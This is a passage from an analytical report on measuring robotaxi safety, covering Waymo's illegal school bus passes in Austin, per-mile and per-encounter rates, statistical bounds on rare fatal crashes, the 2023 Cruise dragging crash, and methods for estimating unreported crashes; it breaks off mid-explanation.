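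Readers can then ask whether the people reporting incidents looked everywhere, or at least in a known set of places and times. Austin's log is meant to cover the whole city, but it includes only incidents that someone reported to 3-1-1 or that a city employee filed. The Dallas Observer counted only two failures to stop for school buses among the log's first 31 incidents of 2026. The count is low mostly because few people report these failures to the city, since the school district's own cameras are the obvious place to find them.

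The last check is whether the same people would have recorded a human driver doing the same thing. San Francisco's fire department form fails because of its title, Austin's log because it covers only automated vehicles, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) because a human driver's mistake isn't an AI incident. A stop-arm camera on a school bus passes because it films human drivers too.

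## One set of school bus recordings, several denominators

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film vehicles that pass while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Software picks out possible violations, and staff at BusPatrol, the company that supplies the cameras, discard the ones they think are legal. District police then decide whether to mail a $300 citation to the vehicle's owner. The procedure is the same for robotaxis and private cars.

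The cameras began recording violations by Waymo's cars in August 2025, but the district didn't see the pattern until a video from another city prompted it to look.

### From a video in Atlanta to Austin's own footage

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car pulled out beside a stopped school bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near students getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. A local television station aired the video. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo told an Austin station that the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. That could explain why the car set off, but it then drove past the extended arm.

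NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and Austin ISD reviewed its footage. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the bus drivers had reported a Waymo car passing them. The district had counted 12 violations by late October and 19 by November 20.

Publicity about Atlanta led the district to search its recordings, but it can't have inflated the early counts, because the cameras made those recordings before anyone was looking for Waymo cars. BusPatrol has a financial interest in finding violations, since fines pay for its system, but that gives it no obvious reason to flag a Waymo car more readily than any other vehicle, and the police check its work.

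Other cities' records are harder to interpret. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. The Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, although Waymo has driven about three times as far there as in Austin. Its cars may behave better in Los Angeles, or fewer cameras may be recording them.

Waymo didn't depend on the district to learn of the problem. Its own monitoring found a violation on September 22 that never led to a citation. Pickford told The Texas Tribune that the company must have known because it paid every ticket on time. That seems inconsistent with an October 29 letter in which the district's lawyer asked for $2,100 in outstanding fines, the price of seven tickets.

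### The recall and the violations that followed

Waymo described the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With that release, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. Engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and November 17.

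This fault can't account for all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, dated from September 25 to November 14. Austin's cameras alone had recorded 19 violations by November 14, so at least seven fell outside that group. Atlanta's count also goes back to May, before the faulty release. So even if the update completely fixed the fault, Waymo cars could still pass buses for other reasons.

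On November 5, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD about its software updates. The district replied on November 20, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five more violations had occurred and the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion was premature, because the last of the five violations was on November 14, three days before the update had reached the whole fleet. The district had better grounds for calling the matter urgent, since one of the five recordings showed a car waiting while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerating while the student was still in the road.

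The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On November 24, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, sent an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* asking whether Waymo would pause service and whether it planned a recall. Waymo declined to pause service.

The first clear evidence that the update had not solved the problem came on December 1. The district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that a stopped bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute when a Waymo car drove past. On December 5, Waymo announced a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. It also said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software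 recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

That month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test. Cameras recorded three more violations before the new year, and others on January 12 and 14. The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23 and later added a violation from March 25, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported.

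On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall has worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)).

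### Whether the fix worked

Austin's recordings suggest that the update reduced violations but did not end them. The cameras recorded 19 violations in the first 12 or so weeks of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Reports of later violations total seven between November 17 and March 25. Allowing for holidays, that is roughly 15 weeks of school, or one violation every two weeks. The weekly rate fell by about two-thirds. If nothing had changed, a drop that large would have had less than a 1% chance of happening.

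If Waymo is right about citations, its cars improved further after March. At the winter's pace, they would have committed ten violations in Austin during the roughly 20 weeks of school between then and November, so luck is a poor explanation for their having none. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so Waymo's cars could still be passing buses in districts that have neither.

NHTSA's statement seems to conflict with the Austin figures, because only seven of the 26 violations reported there came after the update. The agency must have learned of others, either from other cities or from Waymo's own records. If its total includes Austin's 19 early violations, it knows of at least 20 later ones. It has kept the total confidential, and news reports haven't supplied it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) still gave Austin's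 count as 19, a figure nearly a year old.

The update could have made a difference even if most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was much longer and the fleet was growing. Suppose Waymo's cars met four times as many stopped buses after the update as before it. With no change in behavior, 80% of the incidents would be in the later period. If only 60% were, the rate per encounter would have fallen by more than 60%. NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued, but without the number of encounters in each period, we can't tell whether they became more or less frequent. Continued violations are still reason enough to investigate a recall meant to stop them.

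### Dividing by citations, vehicles and miles

By mid-January, Waymo had received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations that Austin ISD had issued since August, or about 0.3%. Pickford conceded in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that this seems "a small drop in the bucket", but the figure is meaningful only when compared with Waymo's share of the traffic around school buses. It would be an excellent record if Waymo's cars made up 3% of that traffic, and a terrible one if they made up 0.03%.

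School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* instead divided the number of violations by the number of vehicles. It counted 8,000 violations by February 10 among the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, or one for every 263 vehicles. Waymo had 25 violations and just over 100 cars, or one for every four, so its rate per vehicle was 65 times as high.

The figure of 100 cars is probably too low. Waymo's published mileage for Austin grew by about 20.5 million miles between the end of 2024 and June 2026, or roughly 260,000 miles a week. According to NHTSA's figures for October 2025, Waymo's 2,000 cars drove 2 million miles a week, an average of 1,000 miles each. At that pace, Austin would have needed about 260 cars, which would reduce the multiple from 65 to about 25.

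Counting vehicles would be misleading even with the right fleet size, because a taxi that works all day meets far more buses than a car that is parked most of the day. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles also belong to people in the suburbs who may never meet an Austin ISD bus.

Dividing by miles removes part of this distortion. No one has published Waymo's Austin mileage for exactly this period, but at the average pace its cars would have driven about 6.6 million miles between August 19 and February 10. Its 25 violations would then come to 3.8 per million miles. If the area's 2.1 million vehicles each cover 12,000 miles a year, they drove about 12 billion miles in the same period, and their 8,000 violations come to 0.66 per million miles.

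Waymo's rate is then about six times the human rate. Chance alone could put the multiple between 3.7 and 8.5, and the uncertainty about the mileage is larger. If only 100 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, Waymo would have covered 2.5 million miles and the multiple would be 15.

| Denominator | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo compared with human drivers | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 0.3% of the total | 99.7% of the total | No comparison possible | Ignores how few cars Waymo has |
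| Vehicles | 1 per 4 cars | 1 per 263 cars | 65 times worse, or about 25 with a larger fleet | Ignores how much each car drives |
| Miles | About 3.8 per million | About 0.66 per million | About 6 times worse, or 15 with a smaller fleet | Includes miles on which no bus could be met |
| Encounters with a stopped bus | Not published | Not measured | Unknown | Needs data that nobody has released |

The per-mile comparison is still unfair to Waymo. It counts human miles on freeways and in distant suburbs, but only the human violations that Austin ISD's cameras recorded. Waymo drove mostly within a 140-square-mile service area. If only a sixth of the human miles were on streets where the district's buses stop, the two rates would be about equal.

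The comparison is also biased in Waymo's favor. School buses run on weekday mornings and afternoons, when many people drive to or from work, while a robotaxi may do much of its driving in the evening or on weekends. Miles driven when no buses are out lower Waymo's rate without showing how its cars behave around buses.

### Whether the cars were repeat offenders

District officials also often pointed out that about 98% of the drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving citations. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune.

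This is an unfair measure of how often the cars break the law, because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. At the pace estimated above, Waymo's Austin cars drove as far in those months as about 1,100 ordinary drivers. That many people would probably also have received more than one ticket between them, even if each stopped offending after the first.

The 98% is also weak evidence that tickets teach people to stop. There was about one violation for every 263 vehicles in the area, so nearly all drivers would have avoided a second ticket whether or not they had learned anything. The 2% repeat rate was higher than the average rate for all vehicles, perhaps because the repeat offenders drove a school bus route every day.

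Pickford's complaint is more convincing as a point about how mistakes get corrected. Citing a human driver informs one person, but citing a Waymo car should inform the company that controls every car in the fleet. The violations after November 17 are evidence that Waymo had not found or had not fixed every cause of a problem it had known about for two months.

### Violations per encounter

A car can illegally pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one, so the most informative denominator is the number of encounters. An encounter is a time when a vehicle approached a bus that had its signals on and was legally required to stop. Dividing by encounters accounts for the size of the fleet, the distance it drives, and the hours and streets it covers.

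Suppose Waymo's cars met 5,000 stopped buses in Austin and passed 25 of them, a failure rate of 0.5%. If human drivers had 2 million encounters, their 8,000 violations would be a rate of 0.4%, similar to Waymo's. If they had 8 million encounters, their rate would be 0.1%, and Waymo's would be five times as high. Austin's citation counts are consistent with either case, because the district counts the drivers who passed but not those who stopped.

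Waymo is the obvious source for a count of its cars' encounters with stopped school buses, since the cars record them. On December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The answer was due on January 20, 2026, but NHTSA's notice of the recall query ten months later gave no count of encounters and no rate.

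Waymo has given only a rough figure for how often its cars encounter school buses. Peña, its chief safety officer, said in January that they handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Dividing the known violations by that figure would understate the failure rate, because the violations come from only two of the cities where Waymo operates. For example, assuming 2,000 encounters a week over 20 weeks of school, the 33 violations known in Austin and Atlanta would be one for every 1,200 encounters. Peña also didn't define an encounter. If the term includes buses that are moving, or parked with their lights off, the true failure rate is higher still.

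The denominator for human drivers is harder to find. BusPatrol's system forwards only suspected violations, but someone could watch a random sample of the full video and count the vehicles that stopped. A careful count would leave out cars stuck behind another stopped car, because their drivers had no chance to pass. It would also separate wide roads from narrow ones, since drivers on the far side of a wide road may not realize they have to stop.

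Waymo may have already made some version of this comparison. Its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, and before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers do the same. The company's claim to be better than human drivers could be right, but outsiders can't check it because Waymo has published neither rate.

Even a good per-encounter rate would count all violations equally, whether a car creeps past a bus on an empty street or accelerates while a child is in the road. Children were visible in six of the Austin videos that local reporters reviewed. Waymo said its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path, a claim that can be checked only against the recordings.

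### Six vehicles and one bus

The recording from January 12, 2026 contains details that a rate cannot provide. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus stopped to pick up students at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

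An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went past. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

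The recording shows that the car noticed the bus and stopped correctly, then left because a person gave it the wrong answer. A table of violations would list this as one more failure by Waymo. The fault behind Waymo's recall was different, because there the software itself decided that the car was in the way. Another software update to fix that kind of fault might not have prevented this violation. Better training for remote workers might have, or a rule that they can't overrule a stop for a school bus. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote workers nearly six weeks earlier, in its letter of December 3.

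The recording also shows four human drivers passing the bus while the robotaxi waited. That is useful context for judging whether the Waymo car was unusually reckless, but it isn't a base rate for human drivers. Investigators chose this stop because a Waymo car had passed the bus, and five human violations at a single stop may be exceptional. The fifth driver, who was behind the Waymo car, may have taken its departure as a cue that it was safe to go, although NTSB doesn't say so. If that happens often, a robotaxi's mistake could cause violations that are recorded in citations as the fault of human drivers alone.

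### Why the crash rate stayed silent

A violation that doesn't involve a collision isn't counted in Waymo's crash rate or the federal crash files. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the agency's investigation into a Waymo vehicle striking a child in Santa Monica began with a crash report that Waymo had to file. The school bus investigation began with a news story instead.

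More driving would not have helped much, because passing a stopped bus very rarely kills anyone. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. Bus drivers' one-day counts, scaled up to the whole country, suggest about 43.5 million illegal passes a year. That is roughly one death for every 12 million passes, and the rate is lower if some of the deaths did not involve an illegal pass.

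If Waymo's cars met 5,000 stopped school buses a week for 36 weeks a year and drove past every one, they would kill a child about once in 67 years, assuming each pass was as risky as the average pass by a human driver. Injuries would be more frequent, but a few extra would barely change a rate based on about 183 injury crashes. Waymo could therefore have published an excellent crash rate even if its cars had never stopped for a school bus.

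By the same arithmetic, if the 25 violations in the Austin recordings were no more dangerous than the average illegal pass, the chance that one of them would kill a child was about one in 500,000. Some were probably more dangerous than average, since there were children in or near the road. The recordings are evidence of a repeated failure to obey a safety law, but they don't suggest that many deaths were likely.

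Waymo made the opposite mistake when it answered questions about the buses by citing its crash record. The company began its statement to FOX 7 Austin by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That may well be true, but the district had asked whether the cars would stop for a bus, and its cameras had already recorded the cars failing to stop two dozen times.

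## What mileage can show about rare and severe failures

Even for collisions, a rate becomes less informative as the outcome gets worse, because the worst outcomes are the rarest. Over the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo had logged by June 2026, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes and 58 serious ones at Waymo's benchmark rates. At the national average, crashes would have killed about three people over that distance. A large improvement is easy to detect against 1,020 expected injury crashes but very hard to detect against three expected deaths.

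### The rule of three

Suppose an event happens at a true rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving one mile without it is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *M* miles without it is (1 − *r*)^*M*, which is very close to e^(−*rM*) when *r* is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−*rM*) = 0.05, so *rM* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*M*

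If a fleet has no events in *M* miles, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*M*. Waymo's cars in Atlanta, for example, had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, so their true rate is probably below 0.35 per million miles. The rate for human drivers there is 0.22 per million miles, so Waymo's true rate could still be higher.

The same formula gives the distance needed to support a claim. *Driving to Safety*, written by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation in 2016, applied it to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving cars, which later became Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra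 and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) made a similar argument and added that a higher safety target takes more miles to demonstrate. It estimated that showing a car is as safe as human drivers would take 30 million miles, and showing it is 1,000 times safer would take 30 billion. Both figures are too low for 95% confidence, which would take three times as many miles by the rule of three. Each is the distance over which a fleet at the target rate would be expected to have one fatal accident, and such a fleet would have none 37% of the time.

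### How far Waymo has to drive

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the distance Kalra and Paddock say is needed rises from 275 million miles to 294 million. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in less than a year and a half.

But these distances apply only to a fleet that has had no deaths, and each death increases the distance required. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warned that the bell-curve approximation in several earlier estimates is inaccurate for so few crashes, so the table uses the exact Poisson method.

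| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a death rate below 1.02 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

The distances in the table are somewhat too long, because they come from comparing one fleet's crashes with the national number of deaths instead of the number of vehicles in fatal crashes. There are roughly 1.4 such vehicles for every death, so correcting for this would shorten each distance by a little under 30%.

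Measuring a fleet's own death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96. At the human death rate of the time, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace, and a fleet safer than human drivers would need even more miles.

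### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars. All three cars were empty, and another vehicle was the main cause of each crash.

In January 2025, a Tesla traveling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including a Waymo car waiting at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. This account comes from Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, an anonymous website.

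On September 14, 2025, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo car in Tempe, Arizona. The car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's federal filing, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Waymo said another vehicle struck the rider less than a second later, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The driver of that vehicle fled, but police caught them, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

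In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian at about 35 mph and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an oncoming Waymo car. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that the Waymo car had detected the man from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph. The man struck the car's left rear side and later died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

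The data for the 271.3 million miles end in June and cover five areas other than Dallas, so they include the San Francisco and Tempe crashes but not the Dallas crash. Waymo's count of three serious-injury crashes includes fatal ones, so the San Francisco and Tempe crashes are probably among the three.

At the national rate of deaths per mile, with 1.4 vehicles involved per death, about four human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo's count of two is half that, but the difference is very weak evidence that its cars are safer. The chance of exactly two would be 15% if Waymo's cars were as likely as human-driven ones to be in a fatal crash, and 14% if they were 80% less likely. The figure of four is also rough, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways.

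The two crashes are slightly better evidence against assuming that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries. If fatal crashes had also fallen by 95%, the chance of two or more would be about 2%. If they had fallen by 85%, the low end of Waymo's interval for serious injuries, the chance would be about 12%. A smaller reduction in deaths would not be surprising, because software can do little for a car stopped at a red light when another hits it at 95 mph.

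Waymo plans to publish a separate fatality comparison when it has enough miles. Over 700 million miles, human drivers would be in about ten fatal crashes. A fleet with an 80% lower rate would average two and have about an 86% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes, which is few enough to rule out the human rate. Waymo will reach that distance in the second half of 2028 at its spring 2026 pace, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

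### How much one event should change a judgement

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Waymo's fatal-crash rate matches the human rate or is 80% lower, and then learns that one of its cars has been in a fatal crash. Over 271.3 million miles, a fleet at the human rate would have a 98% chance of at least one such crash, and the safer fleet would have a 55% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, which raises the probability that the fleet is only as safe as human drivers from 50% to 64%. The change is small because a fatal crash was likely either way.

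An event can be much stronger evidence when the way it happened points to a software fault. Suppose a robotaxi hits someone, stops, and then drives on with the person trapped underneath. Before the crash, an investigator thought there was a 1% chance that the software couldn't recognize a trapped person. Assume that a car with this fault would drive on in half of such cases, and a car without it in one case in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 500, which raises the probability of the fault from 1% to 83%. Because the cars share their software, the whole fleet would have the fault.

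This result depends heavily on how well a one-off explanation fits the incident. If the impact could have damaged a sensor, a car without the fault might drive on in 1 of 20 cases. The ratio would then be 10, and the probability would rise only to about 9%. An investigation into the cause can therefore be more informative than many millions of additional miles.

The number of miles needed also depends on how confident the assessor is before any road testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, considered an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. This assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

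Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death raises the more confident assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The method is deliberately conservative, using the least favorable assumptions that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. Here, it assumes that a safe car would be almost perfect, so any death is strong evidence that the car isn't safe. The calculation is meant for a company that has found no design fault and attributes the death to bad luck. If investigators do find a fault, the company has to repair it, and extra miles with the old software won't help.

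### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In 2023, Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco and reported fewer than half as many collisions. Its benchmark was one human crash every 15,414 miles. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected that the researchers behind the benchmark had a crash rate they called "high confidence" for a small part of the city but used a higher rate for the whole city, which made human drivers look worse. In their own comparison, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Uber drivers did.

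On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. In a recall of 950 cars the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by the company later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. They also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

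The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Alvarez cites the self-driving car veteran Brad Templeton, who thinks that Cruise was not to blame for the initial collision but that its handling of the aftermath contributed to its closure.

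The crash revealed a dangerous fault in what the car did after a collision. Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so the chance of seeing even one by then was only between 5% and 39%. In an injury rate, the crash would also have counted the same as a rear-end bump that left someone with a sore neck.

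The aftermath also revealed that Cruise did not reliably tell regulators the worst part of an event. No crash rate could have shown this, and it is a reason to trust Cruise's published rates less, because the company also supplied the crash reports and mileage behind them.

In the Dallas crash, another vehicle also threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, but Waymo's car stopped immediately and the company released the car's speed and detection distance. The stop is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that Waymo's software lacks Cruise's fault. If the fault made a car drive on half the time, stopping once would only halve the odds that the fault was present. The man also struck the side of the car instead of ending up beneath it, so the crash barely tested for the fault.

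### When the software changes

Past miles are evidence about today's cars only if today's cars drive like the earlier ones. Platform Aeronaut's copies of two Waymo filings list Version 10 of Waymo's software in March 2026 and Version 11 in July. The 271.3 million miles combine several versions, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many of those miles the current version has driven.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the miles driven before a software update count as evidence about the car's safety afterward. Suppose a company updates the software in a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the confident assessor in their example.

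| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence that the update didn't make the car worse, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, although it seems to have started with an advantage. Only miles driven with the new version can reduce the remaining 20% doubt. The same calculation applies when a company takes unchanged software to a new city.

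Waymo replies that it doesn't rely on past mileage to approve a release. It tests each candidate version against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations. It also maintains a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. It then uses crash data from the road to check whether those approvals were sound. On this view, Waymo's long record is evidence about its approval process, which continues from one version to the next.

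This is a good argument, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' table, because strong release testing could justify 99% confidence instead of 80%. But outsiders can't see the test results for each release, so they can't tell which row of the table applies. The process has also missed faults. It approved the 2025 release that made cars drive past stopped school buses, and then the repair that NHTSA is now investigating, as The Machine Record notes. Waymo's injury rate stayed low throughout, so the process seems better at catching faults that cause many crashes than faults that cause few or none.

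Waymo also defends pooling its versions. Researchers who study automatic emergency braking often pool systems from several manufacturers, and dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to detect a difference. Recent miles also make up a large share of the total because the fleet has grown quickly. These are sound reasons for using the pooled rate to measure Waymo's overall effect on injuries, but they don't make it a good way to detect a rare new fault.

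### When the roads change

Moving onto freeways weakens the link more than a routine update does, because the cars encounter situations that don't occur on city streets. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued its June 2026 recall after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Even hundreds of millions of miles on city streets might not have revealed that problem.

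Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so freeway safety needs a separate record. By the rule of three, 10 million freeway miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit about 30 times the national average. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25 mph, so a fault that causes dents in the city could kill someone on a freeway.

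Simulation can provide some evidence before those miles exist. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But crashes between human drivers can't include failures peculiar to robotaxis, such as dragging someone while trying to pull over.

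Continued monitoring can find some of the faults that testing misses, as it did when Waymo detected a school bus violation that never led to a citation. But it works only after the cars are on the road, so the harm a fault causes before it is found depends partly on the number of cars. Suppose new software had a death rate ten times the national average. It would cause about one death every two years in 100 cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week, but about 21 deaths a year in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm while the company looks for faults, though it can't prove that the software is safe.

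## Methods for combining the two kinds of evidence

Outside records can show whether a company's crash count, the basis of its per-mile rate, is complete. A police file, fire log or set of videos may contain crashes missing from the company's list. Researchers in public health, wildlife biology and insurance have worked with incomplete lists for decades, and their methods also suit robotaxi crash data.

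### How many crashes would have to be missing

A tipping-point analysis finds how wrong the data would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For a crash rate, the formula is:

Missing crashes needed = human rate × miles − crashes counted

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS counted 64 police-reportable crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, there would have been about 203. For Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, about 139 crashes would have to be missing from the count, more than two for every crash included. With the city-weighted human rate of 3.84, about 128 would have to be missing.

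More ambitious claims need fewer missing crashes to overturn them, and injury crashes have their own tipping point.

| Claim about Waymo's cars | Missing crashes that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| They crash less than half as often as human drivers | 38 |
| Chance doesn't explain their lower crash rate | 111 |
| They crash less often than human drivers | 139 |
| They have fewer injury crashes (14, against 74 expected) | 60 injury crashes |

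A crash can be missing from Waymo's total because Waymo never reported it, or because IIHS wrongly judged it too minor to count. IIHS found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes it rejected. If that percentage also holds for Waymo's 308 rejected crashes, about 49 of them had such signs. Counting all 49 would raise Waymo's total to 113, still 44% below the human rate. For Waymo to match the human rate, another 90 crashes would have to be missing from the federal files.

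Third-party records give little reason to think 90 crashes went unfiled. Of the 64 crashes, 60 involved at least one other vehicle, so someone outside the company usually had a reason to call the police or an insurer. The insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues found few claims against Waymo. IIHS thinks companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the reporting rules is a business risk. For deaths, Teoh and colleagues relied on the press, assuming any unfiled fatal crash would have attracted a lot of coverage.

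News coverage is a much weaker check on ordinary crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies must file in California. From 2019 to early 2025, the database gained at most 4 automated-vehicle incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. If Waymo had failed to file reports for 90 crashes, few of them would probably have appeared in the database, so their absence from it would be weak evidence that they didn't happen.

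The tipping point also depends on the human benchmark. According to Axios, IIHS estimates that about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. Doubling the human rate to include them would give 8.1 crashes per million miles. That rate would then be compared with the rate for all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes, 7.4 per million miles, which is only about 8% lower. Even that comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because the federal files of the time included light contacts that a human driver might never notice.

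Changes in reporting rules can also make a tipping point misleading. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes a 2015 study in which Snow, Porter and Williams randomly deleted growing shares of reported deer and moose collisions. Their statistical conclusions held until they had deleted about 70% of the records. But Jørgensen and colleagues found in 2025 that a policy change had cut North Dakota's reported collisions far below any tolerable level. Extending the IIHS study past June 2025, when the US reporting rules changed, would carry the same risk.

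Automating the reading of crash narratives would add another source of error. Teoh and colleagues think reading every narrative by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow, and a language model is the obvious replacement. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang edited narratives in ways that shouldn't affect whether a crash is reportable, such as changing the company's name, and the model's answer changed about 18% of the time. A tipping-point analysis based on such labels would have to allow for labeling errors that add crashes to the count or remove them.

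### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many events are missing, whereas a tipping point is only a threshold. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If 80% do, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose a company lists 60 events of some kind, a public list has 30, and 24 appear on both. The company's list contains 24 of the 30 public events, or 80%, so it probably contains about 80% of all events. The Chapman estimator makes a small correction for short lists:

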